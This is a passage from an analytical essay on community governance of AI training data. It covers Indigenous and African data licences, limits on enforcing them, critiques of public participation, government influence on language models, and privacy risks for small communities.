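The Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics) in 2019. They start from the interests of a people rather than the freedom of users. Under these principles, a people should gain from data about them and have the authority to govern it, even if individual members have already consented to its use. The principles have no legal force, so a community needs a licence or contract to put them into practice.

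Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, wrote one of the best-known licences for community data. In 2018 about 2,500 people recorded more than 300 hours of Māori speech for the broadcaster in ten days. Te Hiku regards itself as the guardian of these recordings rather than their owner, and named its licence after *kaitiakitanga*, the Māori word for guardianship. Anyone who wants the data must ask for it and agree to respect Māori values, keep to what the speakers consented to, and pass any benefits back to Māori.

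The Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence (NOODL) relies less on individual permission. *The NOODL license* describes how lawyers at Strathmore and the University of Pretoria adapted Creative Commons terms to be more favourable to developers in Africa and the rest of the Global South. According to *It's the NOODL License* (2025), the idea came from the experiences of African language researchers. CIPIT's *NOODL* reports that Maseno University in Kenya applied the licence in 2025 to datasets in Dholuo, a Kenyan language.

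The Esethu licence, which Rajab and colleagues developed for a dataset of isiXhosa speech in South Africa, is free for researchers and African companies, while companies from elsewhere pay a fee. The licence requires a local partner to spend the proceeds on creating more isiXhosa data, which provides paid work for speakers of the language.

| Licence | Free use | Conditions for others | Who benefits from the conditions |
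| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apache 2.0, CC BY | Everyone | None beyond notices or credit | Nobody in particular |
| Kaitiakitanga | Nobody automatically | Permission from the guardian | Māori |
| NOODL | Easier terms for Africa and the Global South | Sharing of benefits | Dataset creators and their communities |
| Esethu | Researchers and African companies | A fee | Future paid contributors in the language |

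A licence that treats users differently by location isn't open under the usual definition of open data, which forbids discrimination between users. But without a restricted licence, some data may not be released at all. Rajab and colleagues describe a team that collected more than 5,000 sentences in Oshindonga, a dialect spoken in Namibia, but could not publish them because no existing licence would have benefited the people who wrote them. Tarkowski (2026), in *An experiment in equitable data licensing*, also accepts that open frameworks have not dealt adequately with differences in power, and treats NOODL as a promising but limited experiment.

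Fees may not raise much money. Rajab and colleagues project that reinvested fees could expand the isiXhosa dataset from 10 hours to 893 within a year, assuming a monthly income that starts at 1% of the dataset's original cost and grows by 20% a quarter. At the original cost per hour, that income would pay for only about 1.6 more hours in the first year, so the projection must depend on something else, such as much cheaper recording or far higher sales. A company also has little reason to pay more for the data than it would cost to record ten hours of its own.

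The categories raise problems too, because a foreign company might obtain the data through an African subsidiary unless the terms rule that out. Somebody also has to act for the community, which is easier for a broadcaster that people already trust than for anyone trying to represent the roughly 8 million native speakers of a language. A Carnegie Endowment study of African language projects found that the communities involved have different, often conflicting interests. For example, a start-up may want Dholuo data to be as cheap as possible, while the people who record it want to be paid well. If a guardian decides for everyone, members who disagree can be overruled, as a minority can be in a public vote.

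### How far a licence can be enforced

An owner can enforce any of these licences only if they discover a breach and can afford to act on it. If a developer trains a closed model on restricted recordings, the model's answers show little trace of them. Even when the owner has proof, a lawsuit against a foreign company could easily cost more than the dataset did.

A licence also covers only the data its owner controls. In 2023 researchers at Te Hiku objected that OpenAI had trained its speech model Whisper on 1,381 hours of audio labelled as Māori. OpenAI had collected Whisper's training audio from the web, so a strict licence on Te Hiku's archive could not have prevented this. For a language with many recordings online, a community licence may protect the best data but not stop companies from building a usable product.

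National law can override a licence as well. Under Singapore's Copyright Act 2021, anyone with lawful access to a work may copy it for computational analysis, even commercially, and a contract can't remove that right. A clause that forbids training on a published dataset may therefore have no effect there.

A community may protect its data better by controlling who gets it in the first place. It can keep recordings on its own server and either approve each user or run approved training jobs itself. It can then stop future use by refusing access, without having to prove a breach in court. However, this makes it harder for outside researchers to check the data or repeat an experiment, and the community has to pay for the server and for someone to answer requests. A community with little money may have to find a university or company to host the data, which gives the host some of the control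 the community wanted to keep.

### When consultation only adds legitimacy

Some critics think participation can make matters worse. Mona Sloane and colleagues distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice, and warn against "participation-washing", where an organisation presents work or consultation as justice. Abeba Birhane and colleagues distinguish being included in a dataset from having influence over a system. On this view, a company that has already decided to release a chatbot can invite the public to adjust its tone, then cite that involvement when people object to the release.

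Kirk and colleagues partly accept the charge. They describe PRISM as fairly paid and credited work, and justice as a goal they could not achieve alone. Huang and colleagues decline to claim that their participants' votes represent the will of the American public, and they worry that their method could distract from public input into how AI companies are run.

One defence of the procedure used in Collective Constitutional AI comes from the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argues that people who disagree about principles may still accept the outcome of a process that gives nobody an arbitrary advantage. Participants all had the same right to propose statements and vote on them, but they could vote only on statements the organisers allowed. If participants had proposed that Anthropic delay releasing its next model, moderators would probably have removed the statement, as they removed others that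 a constitution could not put into effect.

The strength of the criticism therefore depends on what the participants' answers could have changed. In Collective Constitutional AI, they changed a research model's training, and in OpenAI's consultation, they led to some new guidelines. Both consultations were better than leaving every decision to employees, but neither entitles a company to say that the public approved its product. A consultation does more harm than good if it changes nothing and makes real objections easier to dismiss.

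Making public input binding would answer the critics, but a majority could then impose rules on a minority, and the developer would still be legally responsible for any harm. A more modest commitment would bind the developer to a procedure. Before asking for input, it would publish which decisions are open and how much support a proposal needs. Afterwards, it would have to adopt each successful proposal by a fixed date or publicly explain why it had not. The community could also have a contractual right to withdraw its data from future training. Outsiders could check whether the developer kept to these terms, which they could not do with a promise to listen.

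### Local communities and general-purpose models

Participation works best when people know the setting they are discussing. Patients can say how a clinic's chatbot should discuss a diagnosis, but a general-purpose model will also write code, advise on divorce and translate contracts, often in products that don't exist yet. Harini Suresh and colleagues argued in 2024 that this makes it hard for any community to have meaningful influence over the underlying model. A community also has less influence as more people are consulted. Lao patients who might dominate a discussion about one hospital would cast only a tiny fraction of the votes in a worldwide poll.

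Suresh and colleagues propose a layer between the general model and individual applications, where the people affected by AI in one field, such as health care or journalism, would agree on shared data, rules and tests. For example, Lao hospitals could set common standards for delivering bad news, and each hospital's chatbot would start from these instead of the model's defaults. Patients also wouldn't have to help set these standards again at every hospital.

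The developer of the general model makes some decisions below this layer that a hospital can't change, such as using a tokenizer that handles Lao inefficiently or leaving out some languages. Instructions hardly changed the models' opinions in the Indian study discussed earlier, so if the developer doesn't allow deeper changes, the new layer may have little effect on the model's values. Participation in one field is therefore more useful with open models, whose weights the hospitals could retrain.

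### Governments as sponsors

The Singaporean government sponsors SEA-LION. AI Singapore's *SEA-LION-v4.8 Collection* (2026) acknowledges support from the National Research Foundation, part of the prime minister's office, under a national funding programme for large language models. It also states that the opinions in the report are not the foundation's. Neither the funding nor the disclaimer shows whether the government influenced how the models answer.

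Accountability is a clearer problem, because more than 99% of the people AI Singapore's models are meant for live under other governments. Singapore has about 6 million people, and Southeast Asia has nearly 700 million. If AI Singapore gives Lao too little weight, Lao speakers cannot vote in Singapore to change that.

Some governments have openly tried to shape models' output. China's 2023 rules require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values". In February 2024 an Indian minister accused Google of breaking the law after its Gemini chatbot answered a question about whether the prime minister was a fascist. The following month, India's technology ministry told companies to get permission before releasing insufficiently tested models, but dropped the demand two weeks later. In July 2025 the American president ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's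 standard of ideological neutrality. The American order works through government spending, but China and India put pressure on companies directly, so a population can't escape political influence just by using commercial models.

This influence can also cross borders. Sailor2 and some versions of SEA-LION start from Alibaba's Qwen, so any political caution that Alibaba built into Qwen to satisfy Chinese regulators could remain in a model for Thai or Malay speakers. Researchers could check this by asking both models the same politically sensitive questions in each regional language.

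A government's preferred norms are poor evidence of what its people want, even in a democracy. Governments have their own reasons to discourage criticism, and laws often lag behind public opinion or reflect the views of whoever won the last election. Fear can also keep annotators from revealing where they disagree with their government. In Thailand, insulting the king carries a prison sentence of up to 15 years, so an annotator who marks criticism of the royal family as harmful may disapprove of it or may just be afraid of punishment.

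Suppose 60% of a population want an assistant to discuss a forbidden subject, but a third of them won't admit this to an interviewer. Even a perfect random sample will then put the figure at 40%. Surveyors have an old remedy, randomised response, in which each person secretly tosses a coin. They say yes if it lands heads and answer truthfully if it lands tails. If *p* is the true share and *y* the share who say yes, then

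$$y = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}p, \qquad p = 2y - 1$$

If *p* is 60%, 80% of people say yes, and no single yes proves anything about the person who said it. The coin adds noise, so the survey needs about 2.7 times as many people to be as precise as asking directly. Respondents also need to believe that the coin protects them, which they may not in a country where people fear the police.

The case for public funding is still strong. Companies have little commercial reason to serve small languages, and a foreign company has no better claim to represent Malay speakers than Singapore does. A public funder can also require developers to publish their models, data and methods, so that others can find and reverse a political bias. The best safeguard is probably to keep legal restrictions separate from evidence about values. If a model refuses to discuss a subject because of a law, its developer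 should document this as a legal limit and not as the population's preference.

### Privacy, refusal and misuse

Detailed information about contributors helps developers discover that communities want different things, but it also makes individuals easier to identify. Suppose a community has 2,000 members, and a dataset lists each contributor's gender, age band, religion and occupation. If one member in 2 has a particular contributor's gender, one in 5 their age band, one in 10 their religion and one in 20 their occupation, and these traits are unrelated, typically only about one member will match all four.

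Participants in published datasets already risk being identified. The first isiXhosa dataset under the Esethu licence contains recordings of eight people, with details such as their occupation, education, birthplace, where they grew up and any disability they disclosed. An acquaintance might recognise several of them. They read aloud from a government magazine, so the recordings reveal little about their opinions. PRISM is more sensitive, because participants discussed abortion, immigration and disputes at work, and many countries contributed only one participant. Kirk and colleagues checked PRISM's text for identifying details and forbid users to re-identify anyone, but they acknowledge that the risk remains.

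A project can publish statistics instead of individual records, and add random noise to them so that it is hard to tell whether any one person took part. This method, called differential privacy, distorts results most for small groups. At one common setting, the noise typically changes a count by about 1.4 people, which shifts a percentage by 0.7 points in a group of 200 and by seven points in a group of 20. For very small communities, it may be better to let approved researchers analyse the records on a secure server, and to publish only broad findings that the community has seen first.

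The data can also harm people who never took part. Data on which arguments and tone a community finds convincing would help a political campaign or a fraudster as much as a health service. PRISM's terms forbid re-identification but don't prohibit using the human-written text to design persuasive messages. A government could use similar data to find out which districts tolerate criticism of it. Individual consent can't resolve this problem, because contributors reveal something about neighbours whom nobody asked. That is a good argument for giving the community some authority over the data. Community licences can forbid such uses, but the people most likely to misuse the data are the least likely to obey a licence, so the most sensitive records shouldn't be public.

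Requests for data also demand more of each person in a small community. If a developer wants 3,000 instruction pairs in a language with 15 active contributors, and each pair takes five minutes, each contributor has to work for about 17 hours. If five developers each ask for their own set, that becomes about two working weeks per contributor, and the developers may still end up with the opinions of the same 15 people. Sharing one dataset would avoid the repetition, which is the best practical argument for open licences. A community that prefers tighter control could get some of the same benefit by keeping a common archive and letting developers apply to use it.

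Some communities will decide that the benefits aren't worth the risk or the effort. The developer then learns that the community doesn't want to supply this data on these terms, but nothing else about what it wants. The developer can offer better terms or have its model answer cautiously where a mistake would be serious. Simulating the community's answers with another model would override its decision.
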